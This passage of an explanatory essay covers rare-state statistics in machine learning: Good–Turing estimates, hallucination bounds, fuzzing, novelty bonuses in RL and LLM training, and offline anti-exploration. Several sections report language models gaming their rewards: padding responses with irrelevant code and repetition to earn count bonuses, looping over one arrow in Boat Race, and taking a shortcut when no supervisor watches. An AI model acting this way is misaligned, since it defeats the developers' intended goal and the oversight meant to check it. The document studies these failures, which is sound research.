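Rare inputs can also be easy, so a low count is a poor predictor of failure wherever a rule connects the rare input to common ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example 572 < 120523. There are about a trillion ordered pairs of whole numbers below a million, so most such comparisons have probably never appeared in any text, but a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can still get them right.

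A model can fail on simple inputs. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it wrongly answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. A related model that spelled the word out first got it right, so Kalai and colleagues attribute the error mainly to V3 processing words as fragments instead of letters. Popular misconceptions are a clearer case. A false claim that appears thousands of times in training texts has a high count and low surprisal, and a model may repeat it because it is so common.

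The mistake may also come from a different model than the one that produced the output. Suppose a language model is trained against a reward model and drifts towards a style of answer that is absent from the reward model's training data. That style becomes the language model's most common output, so it has a high count in every batch. It is still OOD for the reward model, which may score it far too high, and choosing the best-scoring of many attempts favours such errors. To catch them, we would have to compare the output with the reward model's training data.

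### Estimating what we have not seen

So far, low probability has been a weak guide to individual failures. Rare states are more useful for estimating the probability that the next observation will be a state not yet in the collection. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, is the number of singletons (states that occur exactly once) divided by the number of observations. If 200 observations contain 12 singletons, the estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

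We can see why by removing each of the 200 observations in turn and checking whether its state appears among the other 199. The state is missing only for the 12 singletons, so 6% of the observations would have been new if they had come last.

We can get the same result from the earlier formula np(1−p)^(n−1), the chance that a state with probability p appears exactly once in n independent draws. Adding this up over all states gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

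Σ p(1−p)^(n−1).

The factor (1−p)^(n−1) is the chance that n−1 draws all miss the state. The sum is therefore the expected total probability of the states that all n−1 draws miss, which statisticians call the missing mass.

The method can be used without knowing how many states exist or how common each one is. But it requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't suit answers pooled over a model's training history.

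Small samples also give rough estimates. With 12 singletons, chance alone typically changes the count by three or four, so the estimate of 6% could easily have been 4% or 8%. Kalai and Vempala use a much looser guarantee. At 95% confidence, it puts the estimate within 44 percentage points of the truth for 200 observations, which is useless, but within 0.6 points for a million.

### Residual risk in software testing

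Software testers can use the same estimate to judge when to stop testing. Fuzzing tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats each input as a captured animal and the behaviour it triggers, such as the path it takes through the code, as the animal's species.

Suppose 10 million inputs have triggered 50 behaviours exactly once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input triggers a new behaviour is 50 in 10 million, so we can expect to need about 200,000 more inputs to find one. If no input has caused an error so far, the first error will be a new behaviour. The next input is therefore no more likely to cause an error than to trigger a new behaviour, so the estimate also gives an upper bound on the remaining risk, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains.

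This link between low counts and errors is useful, and it holds even if most new behaviours aren't faulty. But the estimate depends on the choice of cells. If we classify behaviour only by the path through the code, it won't cover an error that an unusual number causes on a familiar path. The estimate also applies only if the fuzzer keeps generating inputs the same way as before, so an attacker who searches deliberately for a weakness may find one much sooner.

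### Singletons and hallucination

Kalai and Vempala apply the Good–Turing estimate to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which no general rule can reveal. Their argument has three steps:

1. The share of singletons among the facts in the training data estimates how often new text from the same source would state a fact the model has never seen.
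2. A calibrated model generates unseen statements about as often as that source does. Calibrated means that if we group statements by the probability the model gives them, the average true frequency in each group matches that probability.
3. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the training data gives no clue as to which unseen statements are true. Nearly all the unseen statements that the model generates are therefore false.

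With n training documents, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1−δ, where falsehoods outnumber facts by at least e^s to one. For 10 million documents, a million falsehoods per fact and 99% confidence, the last two terms total about 0.2 percentage points. If 20% of the facts are singletons, a perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates at least 19.8% of the time when it generates facts of this kind.

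The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training data contains no errors, and that the world doesn't change. Its most important assumption, called regularity, is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Here, a singleton is a question answered exactly once in the training data. They summarise the result with an example about birthdays: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of them wrong. The exact theorem has larger error terms, which weaken this bound. For a calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

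Some calibrated method provably makes errors at no more than roughly the singleton rate, so no one can raise this lower bound much without further assumptions.

The bound concerns pretrained models because pretraining pushes them towards calibration. If a model gives a group of statements too much probability overall, scaling that probability down improves its training score. Later training can undo this calibration. A model that answers only from a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in this sense. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination by miscalibrating models to put more probability on well-learned facts.

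The number of singletons, or facts seen only once in training, indicates how many other facts of the same kind are missing, and the model invents answers about those. The singletons themselves are true by assumption, and the result does not mean that the model will get them wrong. The singleton rate can therefore help identify subjects on which a model is unreliable, but not which of its answers on a subject are wrong.

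### Objections to the singleton bound

Kalai and Vempala point out that the bound doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most real books and articles appear in many places, such as catalogues, author pages and other bibliographies, so few should be singletons. Something else, such as limited model capacity, must explain those errors.

It is also unclear to what extent more data would help. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make hallucinations as improbable as we like. The proof addresses a different argument for inevitability, based on the limits of computation, and doesn't show that anyone could collect the data. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection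 grows. More data would not lower the singleton rate for facts distributed this way.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question the role of calibration by proving that, under the same assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that gives any probability to unseen statements will hallucinate with high probability, calibrated or not. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops producing unseen statements. They also observe that the framework defines a fact as whatever the source of the training data might state, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination.

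The regularity assumption is the easiest to dispute. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that it leaves essentially no room for a model to say anything both new and true. They assume instead that the training data makes some unseen statements plausible. If each of these statements has a 50% chance of being true, the model should make one discovery for every hallucination among them. If the chance is 10%, it should make one discovery for every nine hallucinations.

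In one study, researchers trained language models to name materials from a description of their structure and properties, then tested them on materials added to a public database after the training data was collected. The training sets varied in their share of singletons, which are combinations of chemical elements that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, one model's chance of naming the right material in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, correct new answers and false ones both became more common.

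Greater variety in the training data doesn't seem to explain the gain, because accuracy still rose with the share of singletons when every training set contained the same 5,000 combinations of elements. But the benefit disappeared when the model trained on the same data three or five times. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to calibration, which worsened most for training sets with many singletons.

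These experiments don't test the Good–Turing step, which assumes that the training data is a random sample. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead chose the examples to produce a given share of singletons, and their selection doesn't affect how many materials remain undiscovered. The results do suggest that a model trained on many one-off examples is more likely to propose something new, and that some of its proposals are right.

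## When does rewarding rare outputs find better solutions?

Rewarding rare outputs helps most when a system seldom succeeds by chance and an independent check can confirm success. The rarity bonus encourages unusual outputs, and the check identifies which of them are worth repeating. If the check is weak, or if merely unusual outputs are easy to produce, the system can earn the bonus without finding better solutions.

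### Games with distant rewards

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past a series of traps before scoring. An agent that explores by making occasional random moves almost never gets that far, and most published agents averaged close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues gave their agent a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01) at each step, where N̂ is the pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.005 at a pseudo-count of 100. Within 50 million frames, the agent could reliably get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. By 100 million frames, one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points, more than any earlier published agent.

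The bonus made less difference elsewhere. When Bellemare and colleagues added it to another learning algorithm and trained on 60 Atari games, the agent failed to do at least 50% better than random play in 10 games, down from 15 without it. The median score rose only slightly, although the agent did much better on at least a quarter of the games. In many Atari games, random moves earn points often enough for an agent to learn from them, so a bonus helps little.

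Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020), in *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, later tested several bonuses with one strong learning algorithm. The bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge but gave no meaningful advantage over exploring with random moves on the wider set of games. The bonuses that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than random moves on easy games. They suspected that much of the progress credited to bonuses came from better learning algorithms. Bellemare and colleagues had also changed how their agent learned from its score, and that change helped with or without the bonus.

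In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) reported the first agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a common test set. The agent still used novelty bonuses, but it learned during training how much weight to give them, so it could explore heavily in one game and hardly at all in another.

### Rewarding a rare way to solve a problem

Like the agent in Montezuma's Revenge, a language model working on a hard mathematics problem is rewarded only after a long series of correct steps. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, try to keep the model from settling on one way of solving each problem. A larger language model, acting as a judge, reads eight attempts at the same problem and groups them by overall strategy, ignoring differences in wording or algebra. For a quadratic equation, the judge would group two attempts that use the quadratic formula together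 and put an attempt that uses factoring in a separate group.

GRPO normally computes each attempt's training signal by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. Hu and colleagues divide this signal by f^α, where f is the number of attempts that use the same strategy and α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary GRPO.

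Suppose four of eight attempts are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the ordinary signals are +1 for correct attempts and −1 for wrong ones.

| Strategy | Attempts | Result | Ordinary signal, each | Signal with α = 0.5 | Signal with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic formula | 3 | Correct | +1 | +0.58 | +0.33 |
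| Factoring | 1 | Correct | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Completing the square | 3 | Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
| Trial and error | 1 | Wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With α = 1, the three attempts that use the quadratic formula get a total of +1, the same as the single attempt at factoring. Training is therefore less likely to make the model drop factoring just because it seldom uses it.

The formula has a less desirable effect on wrong answers. The lone failure keeps its full penalty, while each of the three failures that share a strategy gets only a third of its original penalty. The formula can't turn a penalty into a reward, but it gives the smallest penalty to each instance of the model's most common mistake.

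The judge also counts wrong attempts when it measures how common a strategy is. Suppose five of eight attempts use the same strategy, and one of those five is the only correct attempt in the group. Ordinary GRPO gives that correct attempt a signal of +2.65. With α = 1, the signal falls to +0.53, as if the group's only solution were redundant. Counting only correct attempts and leaving the penalties unchanged would avoid both problems.

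### How much did it help?

Hu and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their main measure is the area under the pass@k curve, roughly the average of pass@k over all k up to a limit. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong school students, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a collection of very hard questions.

| Test | Largest k | Before training | Ordinary training | Rare strategies favoured |
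|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 64 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| AIME | 256 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| HLE mathematics | 64 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| HLE mathematics | 256 | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Physics | 64 | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| Medical cases | 64 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |

On AIME, ordinary training left the model worse than before. This can happen even if single attempts improve, because the model's attempts become more alike and extra ones add less. Averaged over k up to 64, favouring rare strategies scored 0.044 above ordinary training but only 0.029 above the untrained model, so about a third of the apparent gain only makes up for the harm from ordinary training. Hu and colleagues used two years of AIME, or 60 problems, so 0.029 is fewer than two extra problems solved.

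In other settings, the method gained little or nothing. On HLE up to k = 256, it only matched the untrained model. A second model, OLMo-3-7B, also matched its untrained version on HLE up to k = 128, at 0.230. The gains on medical cases were tiny.

The comparison with other ways of preserving variety is more encouraging. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and with a method that concentrates learning on the tokens where the model is least certain. On HLE up to k = 64, DAPO scored 0.201, the token-based method 0.205, and favouring rare strategies 0.217. The physics scores were closer, at 0.361, 0.354 and 0.365 respectively.

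To check whether the model used more strategies, Hu and colleagues collected human solutions to 20 hard AIME problems and sorted them into distinct methods. They then looked for each method among the model's correct answers in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, while the untrained model found two. This is direct evidence of new strategies on a few problems, but without a comparison with ordinary training, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from favouring rare strategies.

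### Safeguards against rewarding rare mistakes

Adding a novelty bonus to a signal can change its sign, whereas dividing the signal can't. With a large enough bonus, an unfamiliar wrong answer can receive a higher reward than a familiar correct one. Developers have tried several ways to prevent this.

*ExTra* gives a novelty bonus only to correct answers. It converts each response into a list of numbers and finds the most similar earlier response to the same problem. The bonus is 1 minus that similarity. Because this measures distance, a single earlier near-copy removes almost all of the bonus, whereas a count-based bonus of 1/√N would still be 0.71 at the second occurrence.

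*ExTra* adds its bonus after GRPO has normalised the rewards. If all six attempts in a group are correct, ordinary GRPO has no reward differences to learn from, so the bonus provides the only signal. The model can then learn to favour a less familiar solution to a problem it already solves every time.

Dai and colleagues instead limit the size of the bonus. If r is the verifier's reward, the total reward is

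r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB),

where B is the average surprisal per word fragment, α scales it (and is unrelated to Hu and colleagues' α), κ sets the cap and ω is a weight that developers can reduce during training. With ω = 1 and κ = 4, a reward of +1 or −1 can rise by at most 0.25. A correct answer then scores between 1 and 1.25, and a wrong one between −1 and −0.75. If wrong answers get a reward of 0 instead, their cap is also 0, and the formula acts as a correctness gate.

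When wrong answers score −1, the bonus means a surprising mistake is penalized less than a confident one. Dai and colleagues consider this an advantage because it corrects overconfidence. They found that in ordinary training, the model gradually stopped being more confident in its correct responses than in its wrong ones, whereas with the bonus the difference persisted throughout. *Rewarding the Rare* takes the opposite approach and reduces the penalty for common mistakes.

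However, GRPO compares the attempts in a group after the cap is applied, and this comparison can undo the cap's effect. Suppose all eight attempts are wrong and each has a reward of −1. Seven get a bonus of 0.05 and the most surprising one gets 0.25, which brings their totals to −0.95 and −0.75. After normalisation, the most surprising attempt gets a signal of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only correct answer among the eight. Training therefore makes this wrong answer more probable, even though the cap keeps its reward negative. This can't happen if wrong answers score 0 or if every attempt reaches the cap.

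*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies its limit after normalisation. Its method, MERCI, uses the coin-flipping approach to estimate 1/N for every word fragment in a response, where N is the pseudo-count. MERCI adds up the 1/N values and takes the square root of the total, because independent errors partly cancel and adding up 1/√N would greatly exaggerate the uncertainty of long responses. It also adjusts for the length of the response.

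Only responses whose novelty bonus is above their group's average get any extra signal. This extra signal can increase the credit for a correct answer, or reduce the penalty for a wrong one, by at most a fixed fraction. If that fraction is 0.2, a signal of −1 can rise to at most −0.8. If every attempt in a group is wrong, the ordinary signal is 0, so the extra signal is also 0 and novelty can't make any of the attempts more probable.

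| Safeguard | Rare correct attempt | Rare wrong attempt | Every attempt wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by strategy count | Keeps its full credit | Keeps its full penalty | No signal |
| Correctness gate | Gets extra credit | Penalty unchanged | No signal from novelty |
| Cap before normalisation, wrong answers at −1 | Gets extra credit | Penalty shrinks | Most surprising attempts can gain |
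| Limit after normalisation | Gets extra credit | Penalty shrinks slightly | No signal |

### Results with the safeguards

The correctness gate produced the largest average gain of the three. In tests of Qwen3-1.7B on six sets of mathematics problems, the novelty bonus in *ExTra* raised average pass@1 from 47.1% to 51.1% and average pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. We can't rank the safeguards by these gains because the studies used different models, problems and measures of novelty.

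*ExTra* takes almost the opposite approach when no attempt in a group is correct. It picks the partial solution that the model wrote with the least uncertainty and has the model continue from there. In a test on 600 partial solutions to hard problems, those written with less uncertainty were somewhat more likely to lead to a correct answer. The correlation between uncertainty and success was −0.229, which is weak but stronger than for any of the 20 alternative measures tested. So when no attempt had passed the verifier, familiar partial solutions were slightly better starting points than novel ones.

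Used alone, this second technique raised pass@1 by 0.9 points but lowered pass@16 by 1.2. Together, the two techniques raised pass@1 by 4.9 points and pass@16 by 6.8. The paper attributes this to the novelty bonus supplying a more varied set of partial solutions to continue from. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the combination raised pass@1 by only 1.0 points and pass@16 by only 2.6.

In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the timing of the surprisal bonus mattered as much as the cap. The bonus raised Qwen3-4B's average score on four sets of mathematics problems from 48.2 to 50.6 when they kept it strong early in training and then removed it abruptly. When they kept it at full strength throughout, the average stayed at 48.2, and pass@16 on AIME 2024 fell from 41.9% to 39.0%. Surprisal doesn't fade with repetition as a count-based bonus does, so the experimenter has to decide when to remove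 it.

MERCI helped most on the hardest problems. When Zhang and colleagues added it to GRPO, pass@256 rose from 50.0% to 60.0% on AIME 2025 and from 76.7% to 80.0% on AIME 2024. Each contest has only 30 problems, so these gains are three problems and one problem, respectively. On three easier sets, pass@k fell by less than a point. Single-attempt accuracy improved on all six sets, by an average of 1.7 points, which is better evidence that MERCI helped than the few extra AIME problems.

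Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to write database queries and tested it on Spider, a set of questions about databases it had not trained on.

| Spider results | Single best guess | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.0% | 94.6% |
| GRPO | 74.7% | 82.9% |
| GRPO with MERCI | 78.0% | 85.6% |

Ordinary training improved the model's best guess but lowered its pass@16 by almost 12 points, and MERCI recovered fewer than three of those points. The untrained model is still the best choice if a user can check 16 queries and keep one that works. As on AIME, comparing MERCI only with ordinary training would make its bonus look better than it is.

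### When the verifier or the count is wrong

All these safeguards depend on the verifier, which often checks only the final answer. If a model reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, its solution counts as correct. Few other attempts share its flawed reasoning, so a method that favours rare correct answers rewards this solution more than a sound but common one. Training without correct labels provides no independent way to tell a rare success from a rare mistake, so the safeguards can't work as intended there.

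Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge in *Rewarding the Rare* may group solutions badly when strategies overlap. Suppose four correct attempts use the same strategy, but the judge puts one in its own group. With α = 1, that attempt's signal quadruples and the other three signals rise by a third. A model could in principle exploit this by learning to make ordinary solutions look different to the judge. However, the four AIME problems with more human methods suggest that the extra variety was at least partly real.

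Models do learn to exploit counts directly. The bonus in *Count Counts* rewarded new lines of reasoning, but it also rewarded Python code unrelated to the problem. Zhang and colleagues had to filter out such code, along with pointless repetition and rare characters that the model produced only to earn the bonus. They also kept high bonuses only when they occurred in runs of neighbouring word fragments. Their later tests suggest that this filtering was essential to the method.

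Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* when they counted states within a single response. They treated each short run of word fragments as a state and counted the different states in the response. A response can contain many new word combinations without any new ideas, and they report that rewarding this count directly led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task any better.

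Wang and colleagues instead penalised wrong answers for being too short and all answers for repeating themselves. This raised average scores by 4.4% on problems like those in training and by 2.7% on other kinds of problems. Here, using the count to penalise repetition worked better than using it to reward novelty.

### A perfect score for novelty can still mean poor exploration

An agent that earns the largest possible novelty bonus may still not explore well. Viteri and colleagues show this in their October 2026 analysis, which defines exploration by what an agent could work out from its history. One policy explores at least as well as another if, in every possible world, the first policy's history is enough to simulate what the second would have seen.

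In the alarm machine example, an agent that chooses inspection passes this test because it knows the rule behind the display's partly random outputs and can simulate what it would have seen in play mode. An agent that skips inspection can't work out whether the alarm will ever ring, because a silent alarm may still ring later. Any guessing method it uses will be wrong at least half the time in some possible world.

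But an agent that maximises its count-based bonus over a long enough period skips inspection. Planning for unlimited time doesn't solve the problem. Every policy then has an infinite total bonus and an average bonus of zero per step, so the agent has no reason to inspect under either measure.

The example is artificial, and the choice between modes is permanent. It also concerns policies that maximise the bonus exactly, which trained systems seldom do, and an agent could learn the answer by accident during training. But it does show that the success in Montezuma's Revenge depended on the agent having to go through new rooms to earn points. If the useful information comes from a dull observation and there is variety elsewhere, the same bonus leads the agent away from that information.

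### The risk of exploring too little

Without a reward for novelty, a model may keep repeating the first strategy that earns a reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied this with text versions of small grid games that other researchers had designed to test AI safety. In some of these games, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao trained four models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward alone.

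They conclude that the models' competence is a disadvantage, because a model that understands the grid goes straight to the nearest reward and hardly ever tries anything else. GRPO then reinforces this behavior, because it can only compare strategies that appear in the group. However, the potential benefit of better exploration varies between games, depending on how well the observed reward distinguishes good strategies from bad ones.

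In Island Navigation, the observed and hidden rewards are the same. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, but the smaller models walked into the water as if it were the goal. The agent loses a point for each step, so ending an attempt quickly in the water scored better than wandering without finding the goal, and training reinforced heading for the water. One of the largest model's runs found the real goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum. Reaching the goal earns a much higher reward, so training favors that strategy once a model finds it.

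In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a circuit, and it earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. The trained models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which gave the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration, because the models never tried a full lap. But a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the game had an observed reward of only 24 and a hidden reward of 48. So even if a trained model had discovered laps, switching to them would have raised its observed reward very little.

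A count-based bonus might help here, though this is a calculation, not a tested result. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps, the circuit has eight cells, and each visit to a cell earns 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to that cell so far in the episode. Moving back and forth between two cells earns a total bonus of about 17, while going around the circuit earns about 30. The bonus would favour laps because they happen to include more cells. If the designers had wanted the boat to stay in one spot, the same bonus would have favoured the wrong behaviour.

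Absent Supervisor is harder to fix. The designers want the agent to avoid a shortcut whether or not a supervisor is present, but the shortcut carries a penalty only when one is, and otherwise earns more observed reward. Çağatan and Zhao told the models to consider unexplored areas and to question whether the obvious move was best. The models explored more at first but still settled on the shortcut once they found it. A novelty bonus might also delay settling on the shortcut, but as the bonus faded, the shortcut would again earn more observed reward.

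Çağatan and Zhao also tried rewarding randomness in the choice of each word fragment. A small reward did not change the strategies the models settled on in these three games, and one ten times larger made their output incoherent. To complete a lap, a model has to keep to an unfamiliar plan for many moves, and small random changes in wording don't help it do that. A bonus based on counts of positions or strategies could encourage such a plan, but only if an attempt sometimes gets far enough to earn it. If the model steps back and forth over the same arrow in all four attempts in a group, every attempt earns the same bonus, and the model still has nothing to learn from.

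## When does penalising rare states prevent errors?

Penalising rare states prevents errors when a system can't test its estimates and those estimates are least reliable where it has little data. The penalty also has to be high on the inputs where the estimates are wrong, and good options must appear often enough in the data that the penalty doesn't rule them out. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots trained on previously recorded data, though one recent study applies the same idea to language models.

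### Extrapolation error

In offline reinforcement learning, each record in the fixed dataset contains a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Many methods update Q(s,a), their estimate of the value of taking action a in state s, towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′,a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state. The records may contain no example of most of these actions, so a neural network has to guess their values from the actions it has seen. Some guesses are too high, and taking the maximum selects them.

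*Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) explains how this extrapolation error builds up. Suppose ten untested actions are each worth 5, and the network's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 6.5. The update passes this excess back to the previous action's value, and taking the highest estimate in that action's state adds more. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and errors of the same size in every state, the overestimate settles at about 14, almost three times the true value of 5.

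Standard methods perform poorly even when trained on recordings of an expert, perhaps because an expert seldom makes bad moves, so the data contains few examples that would correct a network's overestimates of those moves.

### When acting corrects the mistake

An online learner makes the same errors but can correct them. If it overrates an action, it takes that action, receives the real reward and lowers its estimate. Rezaeifar and colleagues note that some overestimation can help, because it leads the agent to try new things.

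However, an online learner corrects its errors only after acting, which may be too late. An Atari agent that walks into a trap can start again and use what it learned. But suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and one untried action would end its only run. Taking that action would lose the rest of the run, worth about 10, and the agent could never use what it learned. For such actions, an online learner has the same reason to be pessimistic as an offline one.

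A count doesn't distinguish an action that could wreck a robot from one that would at worst waste a move. A designer who relies on counts to prevent permanent damage therefore has to penalise harmless novelties as well.

### How much data does the best option need?

For slot machines, we can prove how much protection a penalty gives. Chen and colleagues present a theorem that Rashidinejad and colleagues published in 2021. A learner has n independent records covering A options, whose true mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 1. It chooses the option with the highest lower confidence bound,

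observed mean − √(2 ln(4A/δ)/N),

where N is the number of records of that option and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The penalty is large enough that, with high probability, every true mean lies within its penalty of the observed mean. In that case:

1. The best option's true mean is at most its observed mean plus its penalty, which equals its lower bound plus twice its penalty.
2. The chosen option's lower bound is at least as high as the best option's.
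3. The chosen option's true mean is at least its own lower bound.

The learner therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best option, however few records the other options have. With ten options and δ at 0.05, the loss is at most 0.73 if the best option has 100 records, 0.23 if it has 1,000, and 0.07 if it has 10,000.

Chen and colleagues express this through a coverage coefficient C, which is 1 divided by the probability that a record shows the best option. If n is at least 8C ln(2/δ), the loss is at most

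4√(C ln(4A/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1−δ. If 10% of 10,000 records are expected to show the best option, C is 10 and the limit is 0.33. If only 0.1% are, C is 1,000 and the theorem requires about 29,500 records, so 10,000 records give no guarantee. The learner doesn't need to know C in advance.

When actions lead to new states, C becomes the largest ratio of how often the best policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the best policy visits a pair 5% of the time and that pair makes up 0.1% of the data, C is at least 50. If the best policy visits a pair that the data cannot contain, C is infinite.

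This is still a much weaker requirement than in earlier theory, which required good coverage for every policy. But if C is close to 1, the data shows near-expert behaviour, and copying it may be enough. The penalty helps more when good behaviour is reasonably common in the data but mixed with a lot of worse behaviour.

### Why the penalty belongs on the next action

Rezaeifar and colleagues turned this idea into a method for neural networks, which they call anti-exploration. They take an exploration bonus b and subtract it instead of adding it. The obvious way is to subtract it from the reward:

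r − b(s,a) + γ max Q(s′,a′).

This does almost nothing. The learner applies the formula only to pairs (s,a) from the dataset, which are familiar, so their bonus is close to zero. The untested actions a′ inside the maximum keep their inflated values. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore subtract the bonus from the value of the next action:

r + γ max [Q(s′,a′) − b(s′,a′)].

Suppose a record has a reward of 1 and leads to a state with two possible actions. One is common in the data, with an accurate value estimate of 5 and a bonus of 0. The other never appears in the data, and the network estimates its value at 9 when the true value is 2. Its bonus is 6. With γ at 0.9, the first formula uses the unseen action's estimate and gives 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. The second formula reduces that estimate to 9 − 6 = 3, so it uses the common action's 5 instead and gives 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is correct.

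The two formulas would lead to the same policy if the learner could update every possible pair exactly. If the values Q satisfy the first formula, adding b to both sides shows that Q′ = Q + b satisfies the second. If every pair were updated, the untested action's own update would subtract its bonus. An offline dataset has no record of the action, so this update never happens.

Robots choose from a continuous range of movements, so the learner can't list every action and compare them. Instead, a second network learns to propose actions with high estimated values, which pushes it toward actions whose values are overestimated. Rezaeifar and colleagues also subtract the bonus when training this network.

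They also relate anti-exploration to methods that keep a policy close to the behaviour in the data. Suppose a policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(−βb/τ), where b is the action's bonus, so that familiar actions are more likely than unfamiliar ones. As τ approaches zero, penalising the learner's Kullback-Leibler divergence from this policy, with weight τ, becomes equivalent to subtracting the bonus if every state in the data has at least one action with a bonus of zero.

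### RND fails, then succeeds

RND scores novelty by how badly one network predicts another's output, which made it a natural choice for the penalty. Rezaeifar and colleagues tested whether it could recognise untested actions by taking a recording of a simulated walking robot and replacing its actions with random ones, actions from other moments, or noisy copies. RND's prediction errors were about the same for the replacements as for the recorded actions, so a penalty based on those errors would hardly distinguish untested actions from recorded ones. The researchers suspect that RND works better on images, where even a random network can extract meaningful features.

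They instead used an autoencoder, which compresses a state and action into 12 numbers, then reconstructs the action from those numbers and the state. Its reconstruction errors were mostly higher for the replacements and grew as the copies became noisier.

They then tested the full method on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. D4RL scores run from roughly 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert.

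| Average score | Copying the recorded behaviour | Best earlier method | Autoencoder penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 walking and running datasets | 25.0 | 52.3 | 50.3 |
| 12 robot-hand datasets | 36.7 | 40.3 | 42.6 |

Despite these averages, the autoencoder method failed completely on six of the 12 robot-hand datasets, scoring about zero. Rezaeifar and colleagues also chose the penalty weights by comparing scores on the test tasks. A learner with only old records couldn't do this, because it would have to run each policy to score it.

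RND later worked well as a penalty. SAC-RND, a 2023 method, combined it with SAC, a standard learning algorithm. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared SAC-RND with their own variant, SAC-DRND, in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*. They took the scores for the other methods from earlier papers.

| Method | What it penalises | 18 walking and running datasets | 6 maze datasets |
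|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Nothing | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| SAC-RND | RND prediction error | 82.6 | 60.9 |
| ReBRAC | Distance from recorded actions | 81.2 | 76.8 |
| SAC-DRND | Error and estimated count | 86.0 | 76.0 |

The difference between SAC and SAC-RND suggests that a penalty matters a great deal, and that the earlier failure came from how RND was set up rather than from the idea itself. But on one dataset, SAC without a penalty scored 86.8, the highest of the seven methods compared. That dataset records a running robot throughout its training, from clumsy to skilled, so it probably leaves fewer actions untested.

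Yang and colleagues designed DRND to fix two faults in RND. RND's errors vary arbitrarily between states before training, and after training they barely distinguish states seen often from those seen only a few times. DRND uses several fixed random networks and trains the predictor on the output of one of them, chosen at random each time. Because the choice is random, the predictor learns the average of the outputs drawn so far.

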